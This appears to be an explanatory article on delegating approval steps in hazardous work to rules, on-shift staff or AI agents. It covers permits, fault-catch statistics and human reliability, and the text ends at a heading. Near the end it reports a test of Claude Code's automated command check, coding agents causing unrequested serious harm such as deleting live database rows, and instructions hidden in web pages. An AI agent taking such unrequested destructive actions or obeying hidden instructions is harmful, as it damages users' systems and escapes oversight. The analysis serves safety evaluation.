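# Removing approval steps from safety-critical procedures: what can be delegated to AI agents or on-shift staff, and what must stay

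## Approval steps in safety procedures and why organisations remove them

An approval step is a point in a procedure where work may not continue until a named person or system agrees. Such steps are common in procedures for dangerous work. At many chemical plants, a fitter may not open a vessel until the person in charge of the area has signed, and a patient who needs more of a regular medicine must wait for a prescriber to renew it. The steps exist to catch mistakes before anyone gets hurt. They also take time, a little for the person who approves and often much more for the people who wait.

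Offices began cutting chains of approvals in the 1980s, under an approach that became known as process reengineering. Plants and hospitals also lose time waiting for approvals, but they have more reason for caution because a mistake can injure or kill someone. They can now also use software that reads a request and decides whether to approve it.

### One hot-work permit, from request to closure

Hot work means welding, cutting and other jobs that produce flames or sparks. A maintenance crew welding a bracket onto a pipe rack at a chemical plant, a few metres from lines that carry a flammable liquid, needs a permit to work. This is a formal authorisation that a responsible person gives for one hazardous job after checking its precautions. The permit sets out exactly what the work is, when it will happen and which parts of the plant are safe, according to *Why are permit to work systems important?*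 by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. In the United States, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, requires a permit for hot work on or near a process with large amounts of these chemicals.

The crew's supervisor writes the request, giving the task, place and hours. *ISMS-CR* (2026) describes a system for an Indian railway workshop in which software then checks for expired, duplicate or overlapping permits before anyone reviews the request. The crew may already be waiting by then. The University of Virginia's *Hot Work Safety Program* (UVA Facilities Management, 2022) requires the permit at least 24 hours before a job that needs coordination with ventilation and fire-alarm staff. For emergency jobs, it requires the permit as soon as possible.

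The request then goes to whoever may authorise hot work in that area. This is a handoff, the passing of a case from one person, team or system to the next. Under OSHA's *Welding, Cutting and Brazing*, the fire-prevention rule of the US workplace safety agency, the authoriser must inspect the area and specify precautions before approving the work. Where practicable, the crew moves anything combustible at least 35 feet (10.7 metres) from the work, and otherwise covers or shields it. Floor openings also need attention because sparks can fall through them. The authoriser cannot permit welding in an explosive atmosphere, or in a sprinklered building while the sprinklers are impaired.

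A gas tester may have to take a reading. In the railway system, the safety officer and the person in charge of the area then both sign. OSHA's rule adds a check at the workplace, where the supervisor must make sure that the welder does not start until the supervisor has approved the conditions as safe. The welder also signs, but for a different purpose. HSE explains that the people doing the work sign to show that they understand the risks and precautions.

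The welding itself may take less than an hour. If combustible material is close by, someone trained to use an extinguisher keeps watch during the work and for at least half an hour afterwards, in case something is smouldering. The crew then hands the area back to the operators, who restore the plant to service, and the permit closes. By then, the case for one bracket has been handed over about five times. The *Permit to Work (PTW) procedure* (2026) of Hydro Tasmania, an Australian electricity company, has separate stages for site handover, hand-back, restoration and review.

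HSE treats the permit as a means of communication between managers, operators and the people doing the work, and as a way to keep jobs from conflicting. In the bracket job, the danger is that an operator starts draining a line nearby while the welder is at work. An approver who knows about both jobs can prevent that, even if they find no fault in the welding request.

HSE also says that issuing a permit "does not, by itself, make a job safe". *Permit to Work Systems*, its guidance for assessors of major-hazard sites, lists ways the system can fail, including the wrong type of permit, wrong information on the form and plant handed over in an unsafe state. It also describes an employee who knowingly bypassed the permit system to help an operator. Nobody assessed the breathing line, and the operator inhaled nitrogen instead of air. A wish to help also motivates many proposals to cut approvals.

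Permits awaiting approval can pile up at the start of a shift, when every crew wants to begin at once. HSE recommends spreading the jobs out or adding authorisers at busy times, which shortens the queue without removing any approvals.

A permit covers one job and then lapses, so dropping a signature from all the plant's future hot-work permits would mean changing the procedure. That requires management of change, the formal review of a change to equipment, procedure or organisation before it takes effect. The US rule in eCFR requires plants within its scope to address five matters before making a change: its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, the time it needs and who must authorise it. Removing an approval step at these plants therefore needs authorisation. They must also inform and train the workers whose tasks the change affects before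 the affected part of the process starts up.

### Reengineering and its redesign rules

The business case for removing approvals is older than AI agents. Hammer (1990), in *Reengineering Work*, told companies to stop using computers to speed up old procedures and to redesign the work from the start. Hammer argued that firms had split jobs into narrow tasks and then hired managers to join them up again, that every handoff brought delay and error, and that nobody saw the whole case. One insurer estimated that an application spent 22 days in process but received only 17 minutes of work, less than 0.2% of the time even counting only eight-hour working days.

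Hammer's main example was Mutual Benefit Life, a US life insurer, where an application could pass through 30 steps, 5 departments and 19 people, and typically took 5 to 25 days. The company gave each application to one "case manager", who worked with an expert system (software that applies specialists' rules) and could consult a senior underwriter or a physician on hard cases. Average turnaround fell to between 2 and 5 days. Ford's accounts department, which had more than 500 people in North America, matched 14 items across purchase orders, receipts and invoices before paying a supplier. Ford eliminated the invoice and had a clerk on the receiving dock check each delivery against a database and accept or return it. A computer then matched three items and prepared the cheque. Headcount fell by 75% where the new process ran.

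Hammer concluded from these cases that the people who do the work should make the decisions, and that controls should be built into the process. His method was to ask blunt questions, such as why a requisition needs a manager's signature, whether the signature is a control or a decision, and what would happen if the manager saw only requests above $500, or none. Hammer and Champy's book *Reengineering the Corporation* (1993) brought the idea to a wide readership and defined reengineering as the fundamental rethinking and radical redesign of business processes to achieve dramatic gains in performance.

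A safety manager should be careful with this evidence. A consultant chose the cases, and they are successes. They cover speed and headcount in detail, but the insurance case has no figure for the quality of the case managers' decisions. The possible errors were mispriced policies and wrong payments, most of which a company can correct later. Hammer also insisted that nobody can reengineer in small, cautious steps. He called reengineering "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result", which is close to the opposite of management of change.

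In *Best Practices in Business Process Redesign* (2005), Reijers and Liman Mansar gathered 29 redesign rules from the literature and from practice, and judged how each would probably affect the time, cost, quality and flexibility of a process. Five of the rules directly concern approvals.

| Rule | What it means for an approval | Time | Cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | Workers decide, with less middle management | Shorter | Lower labour cost, unless errors cause rework | May fall, as obvious errors slip through |
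| Control addition | Add a check on what comes in or goes out | Longer | The check uses up resources, though rework may fall | Higher |
| Task elimination | Drop a step that adds no value | Shorter | Lower | May fall |
| Triage | Split one general step into versions for different kinds of case | Shorter | Lower, through better use of staff | Higher, unless specialisation goes too far |
| Exception | Take unusual cases out of the normal flow | Shorter for normal cases | Expertise for the unusual cases costs money | May rise as that expertise builds up |

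On this account, letting workers make the decision saves time but can lower quality, while adding a control raises quality but takes time. Eliminating tasks involves the same trade-off as empowering workers, and control tasks are a typical target because customers see no value in them. The size of each effect depends on the process, so the rules can't determine whether a given approval should stay. Reijers and Liman Mansar's ratings are also qualitative, and by quality they mean the quality of a service. On the pipe rack, missing an obvious error may cause a fire, and rework can't undo the damage.

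Triage, which sorts jobs by risk, looks like an easier choice because it could bring gains in all three columns, and permit systems already use it. OSHA requires management to designate areas for welding based on their fire risk, and requires a designated person to authorise welding in areas not designed for it. A bracket that the crew can carry to the welding shop therefore goes through a much shorter approval process than one already fixed to the rack. Hydro Tasmania also has a class of pre-approved permits. However, a person or system has to sort the jobs, and a dangerous job classed as routine gets only the routine check.

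### What changes with AI agents

When Ford removed handoffs, its dock clerks had to learn to use terminals and decide whether to accept goods. At Mutual Benefit Life, case managers took on the work of whole departments. This limited how far reengineering could go, because whoever took over a decision needed the time and knowledge to make it.

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over several steps and can act through software tools. *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa, 2026) distinguishes agents from older automation by how they handle unforeseen cases. Rule-based software suits tasks for which designers can foresee every case, and it may have to stop or ask a person when something unforeseen happens. An agent assesses the state of the process, weighs the options and acts within constraints that managers set. This is a position paper,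 so it describes what such systems should do and does not report a trial of one on a hazardous site.

For the bracket, an agent could read the request, the gas reading and the other permits open in the area, check them against the site's conditions and issue the permit. This would remove the handoff to the authoriser without passing the work to another person, which is new. But the agent works from records, and OSHA requires the authoriser to inspect the place. The agent could account for an uncovered drain under the rack only if a person or a camera had recorded it.

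Some recent tools support safety decisions without making them. *PermitGPT* (2026) presents a system that sorts descriptions of construction work by likely hazards, permit needs and effects on the community, for inspectors or municipal staff to review. *HARNESS* (2025) uses language-model agents to retrieve past incidents and forecast hazards for people planning work at US Department of Energy sites. In the trade-press article *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, Shah (2026) describes agents that link reports, inspections and change requests. Shah advises companies to treat introducing such an agent as a change in its own right, with a hazard assessment and consultation of the affected workers.

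An organisation can let an agent make some decisions without approval by setting delegation limits, the written conditions under which a person or agent may decide without asking. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of individual actions, and proposes the same for agents. The agent acts within its limits, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate the case or abstain outside them. Where it can only estimate whether an action is within limits, the confidence it needs stays the same or rises as the action becomes more serious. *Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) likewise has both people and programs work within explicit frames.

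### Four changes that look alike

"We removed the approval" can describe at least four different changes on the plant, even though a flow chart would show only that the approval box and the wait for it are gone.

The organisation may have deleted the step, so that, for example, the area manager no longer signs hot-work permits and nobody else does the manager's checks. Little is lost if the manager never looked at the permits, but if only the manager knew what else was going on in the area, the procedure no longer uses that knowledge.

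A fixed rule can also take over the check from the approver. For example, the permit software rejects any hot-work request for a building whose sprinklers are out of service, much as the software in *ISMS-CR* tests for overlapping permits. An interlock is a physical device that prevents an action until some condition holds, such as a welding socket that has no power while a gas detector reads above its limit. The check still happens the same way every time, but it covers only what its designers thought of.

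The decision may instead have moved from managers and specialists elsewhere to on-shift staff, the people running the plant, ward or vehicle at the time. For example, a shift supervisor might look at the pipe rack at three in the morning and decide without ringing the area manager. A person still makes the judgement, but that person is closer to the hazard and perhaps also under more pressure to get the job done.

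Moving the decision to an AI agent also keeps a judgement in the procedure, but software makes it. People often call this "automated approval", a term they use for fixed rules as well. The difference matters when someone has to check the arrangement in advance. An engineer can list a rule's conditions and test each one, but an agent may meet a case that nobody listed and still give an answer.

Real projects combine these changes. In one redesign, Ford deleted the invoice, gave the matching to a fixed rule and moved the decision to accept goods to the dock. Authority can also shift without changing the chart, because an authoriser who signs whatever the software recommends still counts as an approval step. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on a distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. It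 argues that a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

The law reserves some approvals for particular people. Others are material safety controls, meaning steps whose removal would noticeably raise the chance or severity of a serious accident, and some are neither. An organisation can't tell which kind a step is from its name, so for each one it has to ask which of the dangerous requests it now stops would get through if the approval were removed, or were given by a rule, on-shift staff or an AI agent instead.

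## Finding out what each approval step does

An approval can do more than stop a bad request, though some approvals do nothing. The approver may catch an error or notice that the request clashes with another job, as an area authoriser might for the bracket on the pipe rack. Signing can also commit resources, such as a technician's afternoon, let the approver know what is about to happen, or establish who answers for the decision later.

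### Five signatures to disable a trip

In a fictional example, a tank at a fuel depot receives petrol by pipeline, and control room operators follow the level on a gauge. A separate switch near the top of the tank automatically closes the inlet valve if the petrol reaches it. This shutdown is the tank's high-level trip. The switch has started giving false alarms, and a technician needs the trip disabled from 10:00 to 14:00 to replace it. No automatic system would stop the tank from overfilling during that time, so the technician writes on the request that the inlet valve will stay shut until the trip works again.

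Five people approve the request in turn.

| Who signs | What they look at | What the signature does |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance supervisor | Whether the job requires disabling the trip, and whether four hours is realistic | Catches errors in the request; commits a technician and a new switch |
| Control-room operator | Deliveries due into the tank | Passes on the information that the trip will be off; prevents a clash with a delivery |
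| Shift supervisor | Other jobs on the site that day, and other safety devices that are out of service | Prevents clashes between jobs |
| Process safety engineer | Whether a shut inlet valve is an adequate substitute for the trip | Catches errors that the others lack the training to see |
| Operations manager | A form with four signatures on it | Fixes accountability; commits the depot to postponing deliveries |

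Suppose the depot drops the operator's signature because the operator has never rejected a request. A delivery could then start without anyone in the control room knowing that the safety trip was switched off. An automatic message could carry the same information, provided that the operator reads it.

The manager's signature is the one that may not be needed. The manager may be the only person who can postpone a delivery, in which case the signature matters on days when a delivery is due. On other days, the manager may be signing because four people have already signed.

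### What records, interviews and observation can show

The rejection rate, which most organisations would look at first, is easy to misread because it doesn't show the catch rate, the share of faulty requests that a reviewer stops. If the operations manager has rejected 2 of the last 200 requests, there may have been 2 faulty requests, both of which were stopped, or 20, of which 18 were approved. The log would look the same in both cases.

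Even a log with no rejections is weak evidence about whether an approval step is useful. If 2% of requests are faulty and the manager stops half of those, each request has a 1% chance of rejection. The chance of seeing no rejections in 200 requests is then 0.99^200, or about 13%. A manager who never reads the requests would produce the same log, and so would a strict engineer whose reputation makes everyone prepare their requests properly. The requests might get worse once that engineer stopped signing.

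Amendments are more informative than rejections. An engineer who never rejects a request but adds a precaution to one in six is clearly having an effect. Measuring this requires someone to compare each submitted form with its final version and separate changes that affect the hazard from corrections to dates and spelling. The comparison will miss many amendments, because the engineer rings the technician, who rewrites the request before submitting it.

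Time stamps help in a cruder way. A manager who opens a six-page request and approves it eight seconds later didn't read it then, though they may have discussed it at the morning meeting. A two-day gap is mostly waiting time, so it can't show how carefully anyone read the form. Batches are worth looking for, such as fifteen approvals within a minute at the end of a shift, as are signatures added after the job had started, which can't have prevented anything.

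Interviews can fill some of these gaps if the questions are concrete. *Safety clutter* (Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, 2026) studied safety activities that take up time on American building sites without making the work safer. In a pilot on two sites in Colorado, workers often found it hard to describe such activities in the abstract, so the researcher followed crews through whole shifts and asked what they were doing at the time, what it was for, who took part, and how many steps and approvals it took.

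At the depot, an interviewer could ask the engineer to take out the last request and explain what they checked and what would have made them refuse it. The interviewer could also ask the technician what they would have left out had they known that no engineer would read the form, and this answer may be more revealing. Both have an interest in the outcome. Approvers tend to defend their own step, and people who wait for an approval tend to think it useless.

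*Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk published by WorkSafe Queensland, advises managers to doubt what they believe about their own safety activities and to find out how people use them. For an approval, this means sitting beside the approver for a few shifts. An observer can see whether the approver opens the delivery schedule before signing, and can hear the phone calls where much of the checking may happen. People take more care while someone is watching, so the first few shifts will probably make the step look better than it is.

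| Function | Evidence that the step performs it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Amendments that add or correct a precaution | Amendments that only tidy the form |
| Preventing clashes | The approver moves or delays a job because of another one | A scheduler would have moved the job anyway |
| Committing resources | Nobody releases the people, parts or money until the signature is there | The technician starts on a verbal promise |
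| Passing on information | The signer acts on it, for example by marking the trip as off on the control panel | The signer knows, but the next shift doesn't |
| Fixing accountability | Everyone in the chain names the same person as the one who decided | Each signer relies on the next |
| Nothing | No sign of any of the above over a long period | The step exists for a fault so rare that it hasn't come up yet |

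The last row is the hardest to settle from past evidence, because a year of requests may not include one that the step is meant to stop.

### Looking for unsafe approvals with STPA

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way of looking for dangers that haven't shown up in the records. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it with her colleagues. The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the hazards that lead to them, which at the depot means petrol overflowing the tank. The analyst then draws the system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that act on a process and receive feedback from it. Next, the analyst looks for the circumstances in which each control action would be unsafe, and then for the causes. An approval is a control action, so it can be analysed in the same way.

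If nobody gives the approval, the faulty switch stays in place and may fail to act when the tank really is too full. Or the technician may get tired of waiting and disconnect it without telling anyone. A long chain of signatures can therefore cause unauthorised disconnections as well as prevent them.

Somebody might give approval when it is unsafe to do so. The tank may be filling at the time, or the ordinary level gauge may also be broken, which would leave the control room with no reliable reading.

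**What if the approval comes too early, too late or in the wrong order?** If the operator signs at 08:00 and the pipeline company moves a delivery forward at 09:30, the approval is based on an outdated schedule. A signature at 11:00 for work that began at 10:00 is too late. If the manager signs before the engineer's review, the engineer may hesitate to reopen a decision the manager has already made.

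**What if the approval lasts too long or ends too soon?** The technician may finish at 14:00 and forget to switch the trip back on, leaving it off when the tank fills overnight. If the approval lapses after four hours but the repair takes six, the control room may assume that the trip is working while its switch is still out for repair.

The analyst then asks how each of these could happen, focusing on what the approver believed and where that belief came from. The operator has a gauge and a delivery schedule, but the manager has only the form and must rely on what the others have written on it.

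Going through the questions also shows that the depot's procedure has five people agree to switch the trip off but requires no signature for switching it back on. A better rule might have the approval lapse at 14:00 unless the shift supervisor renews it, and require the control-room operator to test the trip before the inlet valve opens. This would add a check, although the review began as an attempt to remove some.

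STPA produces no probabilities. It can identify fourteen ways an approval might be unsafe without showing which ones to spend money on, and the analysts will miss anything that nobody taking part knows about. The method has already been applied to the design of automated work processes in the nuclear industry. The *Plant Modernization* page of the US Department of Energy's Light Water Reactor Sustainability Program lists two 2023 reports on an STPA-based method for designing systems that give nuclear staff the information they need for a task.

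### Safety clutter

In 2018 Drew Rae, David Provan and colleagues used the name "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out for safety but that don't make the work itself safer. Raheemy and colleagues' summary of the paper lists three ways clutter builds up. Duplication means having several activities that serve the same purpose. Generalisation means applying a rule where it wasn't meant to apply, as the depot would if it required all five signatures to silence an alarm on a rainwater tank. Over-specification means making a simple precaution so detailed that it becomes a bureaucratic burden. Rae and colleagues also observed that it is easier to add a safety task than to remove one. Accidents often lead to new tasks, but people rarely have occasion to reconsider old ones.

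It therefore helps to find out when and why the depot added each signature to the form. If it added the operations manager's signature after a spill, the report on that spill may show what the manager was supposed to notice.

Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, distinguish the activities organisations use to manage safety from actually preventing injuries. They argue that these activities are primarily a performance, and that preventing injuries is only part of their purpose. On this view, an approval could survive for years because it reassures head office or an inspector, and someone who proposes removing it should expect objections that have little to do with the physical hazard.

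Rae's test for duplication, given in the notes to the podcast episode *What is safety clutter?*, is that if two activities perform the same function, at least one is unnecessary. This works for two forms that collect the same data, but it works poorly for two people who check the same request, because the second may catch a fault that the first missed.

The evidence on clutter is mostly the opinion of people in the industry. Raheemy and colleagues held three sessions of about seven hours each with a panel of 29 construction safety professionals, and one researcher spent about 200 hours with 26 people on 11 sites. They derived 11 types of clutter in two broad forms. Pure clutter has little value however well people do it. Conditional clutter is a useful activity spoiled by its design, delivery, access or use, for example because it is excessive or irrelevant to the job. If the engineer at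 the depot receives an unreadable scan of the tank drawing, the approval is conditional clutter, and the depot should keep the engineer's approval step and fix the scan.

This helps in deciding what to look for, but it can't establish that a particular approval is safe to remove. The panel came from the membership of a single research alliance, and the researchers compared opinions and field notes but didn't measure how injuries changed when a site dropped an activity. They say that a direct causal link between clutter and serious injuries needs more evidence, and they warn that an organisation may cut too broadly and weaken its protection. Judging by experience is especially risky where accidents are rare. A technician who has disabled forty trips without trouble has good reason to think the engineer's signature is pointless, but the gauge may also be broken the next time they disable one.

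### The Idaho study of nuclear maintenance

In *Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (August 2024), Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, mapped a much longer process: how a nuclear plant decides on, prepares and carries out maintenance. They wrote each decision as a question and each action as a command, then estimated who does each step, how many minutes it takes and how often it comes up. They also named the kinds of AI that might do each step instead, such as software that classifies a report or reviews a document against a procedure.

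The review of work packages, the most expensive step in the study, shows how the method works. A work package is the file of instructions and precautions for a job, and the groups affected by the job review it before work goes ahead. The estimate assumes that four reviewers spend five minutes each, or 20 minutes in all. In 10% of cases, two people then spend half an hour each agreeing on changes, which adds 6 minutes to the average. At 10,000 packages a year and $200 per hour of staff time, 26 minutes per package costs about $867,000 a year for each reactor unit.

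In their summary, Al Rashdan and colleagues estimate that using AI to automate 131 steps could save $14.5 million per unit a year. Neither figure quite matches their tables. The savings for the six phases of work add up to about $14.0 million, out of a total cost of $18.4 million. The 131 steps are all the steps in the tables, including 20 for which they expected no saving from AI, sometimes because a simple database query would do, and one, the physical work itself, that they left out of the calculation.

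The researchers estimated that AI could save 99.1% of the cost of planning, where staff write instructions and assemble the work package, but only 40.1% of the cost of execution, where people have to fetch parts, set up the work area and talk to each other. The planning figure is less striking than it looks because it leaves out some work that software can't do. Planners sometimes walk to the site to check that their instructions fit the place, and the study counts only the time they spend updating the file afterwards. The planning savings also depended heavily on kinds of AI that the researchers considered unready for use in 2024.

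The researchers' assumptions matter even more for approvals. They counted a step as fully automated even where a tool would only help a reviewer work faster, except for two functions that help people write entries, which they gave half credit. The savings are therefore upper limits. Industry experts estimated the minutes and frequencies, and the researchers left out rare and exceptional cases.

They treated the various checks on a job quite differently from one another.

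| Check | Who does it | How often it leads to a change or a refusal | Labour cost per unit a year | Saving credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the work package | Four reviewers, 5 minutes each | 10% | $867,000 | 100% |
| Check-in with operations before work starts | Two people, 5 minutes each | 5% | $335,000 | 0% |
| Supervisor's approval of finished work | One supervisor, 5 minutes plus 5 to update the file | 5% | $425,000 | 81% |
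| Final check that the file is complete | Records staff, 10 minutes | 5% | $383,000 | 100% |

At the check-in, the maintenance crew and the operators discuss whether the plant is in a safe state for the job. Its stated purpose is to make the crew aware of hazards and the operators aware of the work. The researchers left this step to people. They also left both risk-screening steps to people, because they considered those steps too risky and complex to automate effectively.

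The study treated the approval of the work package in the opposite way. AI would compare the package with the relevant policies and procedures and answer yes or no. But the four groups who read a package also learn that the job is coming, much as the operator at the depot learns that the trip will be off. The study's calculation doesn't include the loss of this benefit.

The researchers' own test gave little support for full credit. They asked Phi-3 mini, a small language model, whether each of 100 entries in operators' logs described an equipment failure. It scored about 76% on a measure that combines the share of real failures it found with the share of its alarms that were right. The score fell slightly when they added official definitions of a failure and of the equipment involved. Newer models are far more capable, so the test is now mainly of historical interest, but it does show that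 the savings estimate came before any evidence that software could do the reviewing.

The study mainly measures labour cost. Its tables assign the same minutes and the same value to a reviewer who corrects a spelling mistake and one who notices that the crew is about to open a pressurised line. On the study's figures, reviewers ask for changes to about 1,000 work packages a year at each unit. A plant could check what was wrong with those packages and sort them by what might have happened if the work had gone ahead unchanged. It would learn far more about the approval from this than from its cost of $867,000. Staff minutes also leave out the hours that a crew spends waiting, which are often why people want to remove an approval.

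### Later work from 2025 and 2026

Follow-up work has focused on what the software can do. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Interpret Technical Specifications* (2025), Mapes, Al Rashdan and colleagues tested language models on the documents nuclear plants submit to request licence changes. The best models scored as high as 100% on questions about these documents, but gave wrong answers when the researchers slightly reworded the prompt. None of the less advanced models scored above 60% on a separate set of 450 questions. Sensitivity to wording would be a serious fault in an approver, because a technician could rephrase a rejected request and try again. Newer models may be less sensitive, and a plant could check this by submitting the same request in several wordings.

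Other projects keep a person in charge of the decision. In *O&Mgpt*, Khojandi, Coble and colleagues (2025) propose a tool that helps experts prioritize nuclear work orders. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)*, Boring, Spielman and colleagues (2026) offer a structured way to evaluate language models before the industry relies on them.

The consultancy ScottMadden, which helped validate the time estimates in the Idaho study, has since counted more than 60 uses of AI at over ten US nuclear operators (*AI in Nuclear Operations*, 2026). About 60% are in active use although nobody has put a figure on their benefit. Staff report saving time, but few companies can say what that time is worth. ScottMadden sells advice on such projects, so it has no obvious reason to understate the benefits.

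ScottMadden also goes further than the Idaho researchers on one approval, the committee review of condition reports. Staff at a nuclear plant write these reports whenever they find something abnormal, and the committee meets to decide how serious each one is and what to do. The Idaho researchers, Al Rashdan and colleagues, assumed that these meetings would continue and counted no savings from AI on them. ScottMadden asks whether every report still needs to reach the committee, or only the exceptions that software picks out. A plant could begin to answer this by going through the minutes of past meetings, marking each report where the discussion changed the outcome, and checking whether the software would have picked it out.

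## How much risk an approval step removes and how much it adds

How much safety each of the five signatures adds to the depot's request to disable a high-level trip depends on how often requests are faulty and whether the signer notices faults that the others missed. Five signatures therefore don't make the request five times safer. Approvals also do harm, because the faulty switch stays in place while the form circulates and approvers sometimes reject sound requests.

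### Faults that get past two reviewers

With two reviewers, the share of all requests that are faulty and go ahead anyway is:

fault rate × first reviewer's miss rate × second reviewer's miss rate on the faults that the first one missed

A reviewer's miss rate is the share of faulty requests they approve, or 100% minus their catch rate. The share that gets past several reviewers is the product of their miss rates, where each later reviewer's rate is measured only on the faults that all earlier reviewers missed.

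Suppose that 1% of the depot's requests are faulty, and that the maintenance supervisor and the process safety engineer each miss 20% of the faulty ones. (These figures are invented.) Out of 10,000 requests, 100 are faulty and the supervisor lets 20 of them through. If the engineer is just as likely to miss those 20 as any other faulty requests, 4 get past both. But the 20 are the ones the supervisor missed, perhaps because the drawing of the tank is out of date, and an engineer who uses the same drawing will probably miss more than 4 of them.

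This tendency of a second check to miss the same faults as the first is called dependence. Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980) quantifies it as part of a method called THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction). The analyst starts with N, the miss rate the second person would have if the first had no influence, and chooses one of five levels of dependence. Low, moderate and high dependence raise N by a twentieth, a seventh and half of the gap between N and 100%, respectively.

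| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate | If N is 20% | Faulty requests that pass, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 4 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 4.8 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 6.3 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 12 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20 |

The supervisor alone would pass 20, as would two completely dependent reviewers. An independent engineer would stop 16 of those 20, but a highly dependent one would stop only 8.

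Swain and Guttmann offer rules of thumb for choosing the level of dependence. Dependence rises when two checks happen close together in time or place, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities. An analyst who hesitates between two levels should choose the higher one. In their tax return example, someone who immediately re-adds a column in the same order will probably repeat any mistake. Adding from the bottom up makes that less likely, and waiting a day makes the second sum practically independent of the first. But someone who misunderstood an ambiguous instruction on the form will probably misunderstand it again the next day.

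The handbook also estimates how often a checker misses an error. For routine checks of another person's work, the estimate is 10% with a checklist or written procedure and 20% without one. It falls to 5% for a one-off check, because the break in routine makes people more alert, and to 1% if the checker takes a measurement. When several people repeat the same routine check, Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence between their checks and give no credit for anyone after the second.

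That last rule makes a large difference at the depot. Five independent reviewers who each missed 20% would let through about 3 faulty requests in a million. Two highly dependent reviewers would let through 1,200 in a million, nearly 400 times as many, and the rate stays there if the other three add nothing. The true rate is probably between the two, because the depot's approvers don't all repeat the same check.

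Most of these numbers are based on judgement. Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they relied on their experience in weapons production and on studies of factory inspectors, who found 30% to 90% of the defects. They also tried a scale that put low dependence a quarter of the way to 100%, but dropped it because the jump from zero to low dependence looked much too large.

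The formulas can also give impossible answers, as Herberger and Boring (2016) point out in *Human Failure Event Dependence*. Suppose the engineer missed only 4 of the depot's 100 faulty requests. Even if the supervisor missed the same 4, the engineer would have missed only 4 of the 20 requests the supervisor missed, or 20%. The formula for high dependence gives 52%. Herberger and Boring also object that THERP leaves out negative dependence, where one person's failure makes the next person less likely to fail. Swain and Guttmann considered this rare in nuclear plants, but an organisation would want it from a second approver, someone especially good at spotting what the first tends to miss.

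In 2021 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a newer model for analysing how the first failure changes the situation in which the next person acts. At the depot, this might mean checking whether the supervisor's signature makes the engineer read the form less carefully. Swain and Guttmann already thought that a checker who believes a colleague is reliable doesn't expect errors and often misses even an obvious one.

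### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Dependence is easier to measure when two reviewers judge the same cases separately, which rarely happens in ordinary work. The best recent figures come from software development. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs programs. It used to ask the user for permission before running a command or changing a file, so the user was an approval step. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing these prompts for most individual and small-team subscribers with auto mode, an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones.

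Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the decision. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also tested the automated check on the same commands.

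The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check stopped it | Check let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The column for the check's 116 misses matters most for deciding whether to keep a person behind the software. If people and software missed commands independently, the testers would have caught 13.6% of those 116, or about 16, but they caught only 6. This is presumably because some commands were harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. Adding a tester behind the check would have reduced the number of dangerous commands let through from 116 to 110.

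An analyst should be wary of THERP's dependence levels, because the same table gives a different level depending on which reviewer the calculation starts from. The testers missed 86% of all the commands and 95% of those that the check had missed. That increase is about 60% of the distance from 86% to 100%, which is more than THERP's high dependence. In the other direction, the check missed 11.0% of all the commands and 12.1% of those that the testers had approved, an increase of about 1% of the distance to 100%, or practically zero dependence. Herberger and Boring prove that the formulas are consistent in both directions only if the two reviewers have the same miss rate, and here the rates are far apart. It is better to work from the counts when they exist.

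The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This fits figures from ordinary use, where users reject only 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude Code puts to them before starting work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look harder at plans. That may be right, though a user can also reject a safe plan because it is a clumsy way to build the program. Either way, a plan gives the user something to think about, unlike many of the command requests that come late in a long session.

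Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

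The experiment also has limits. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. Each session contained only one planted command, so the results are weak evidence about how people behave when they meet dangerous requests often. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it does not report how often the check wrongly blocked safe commands, although one customer, Gusto, found at least one block in about 10% of sessions. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

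In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) agreed that the check was better than repeatedly asking people to confirm actions, but noted that it would still let through 11% of dangerous actions. Willison also wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files.

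### Rare faults and tired reviewers

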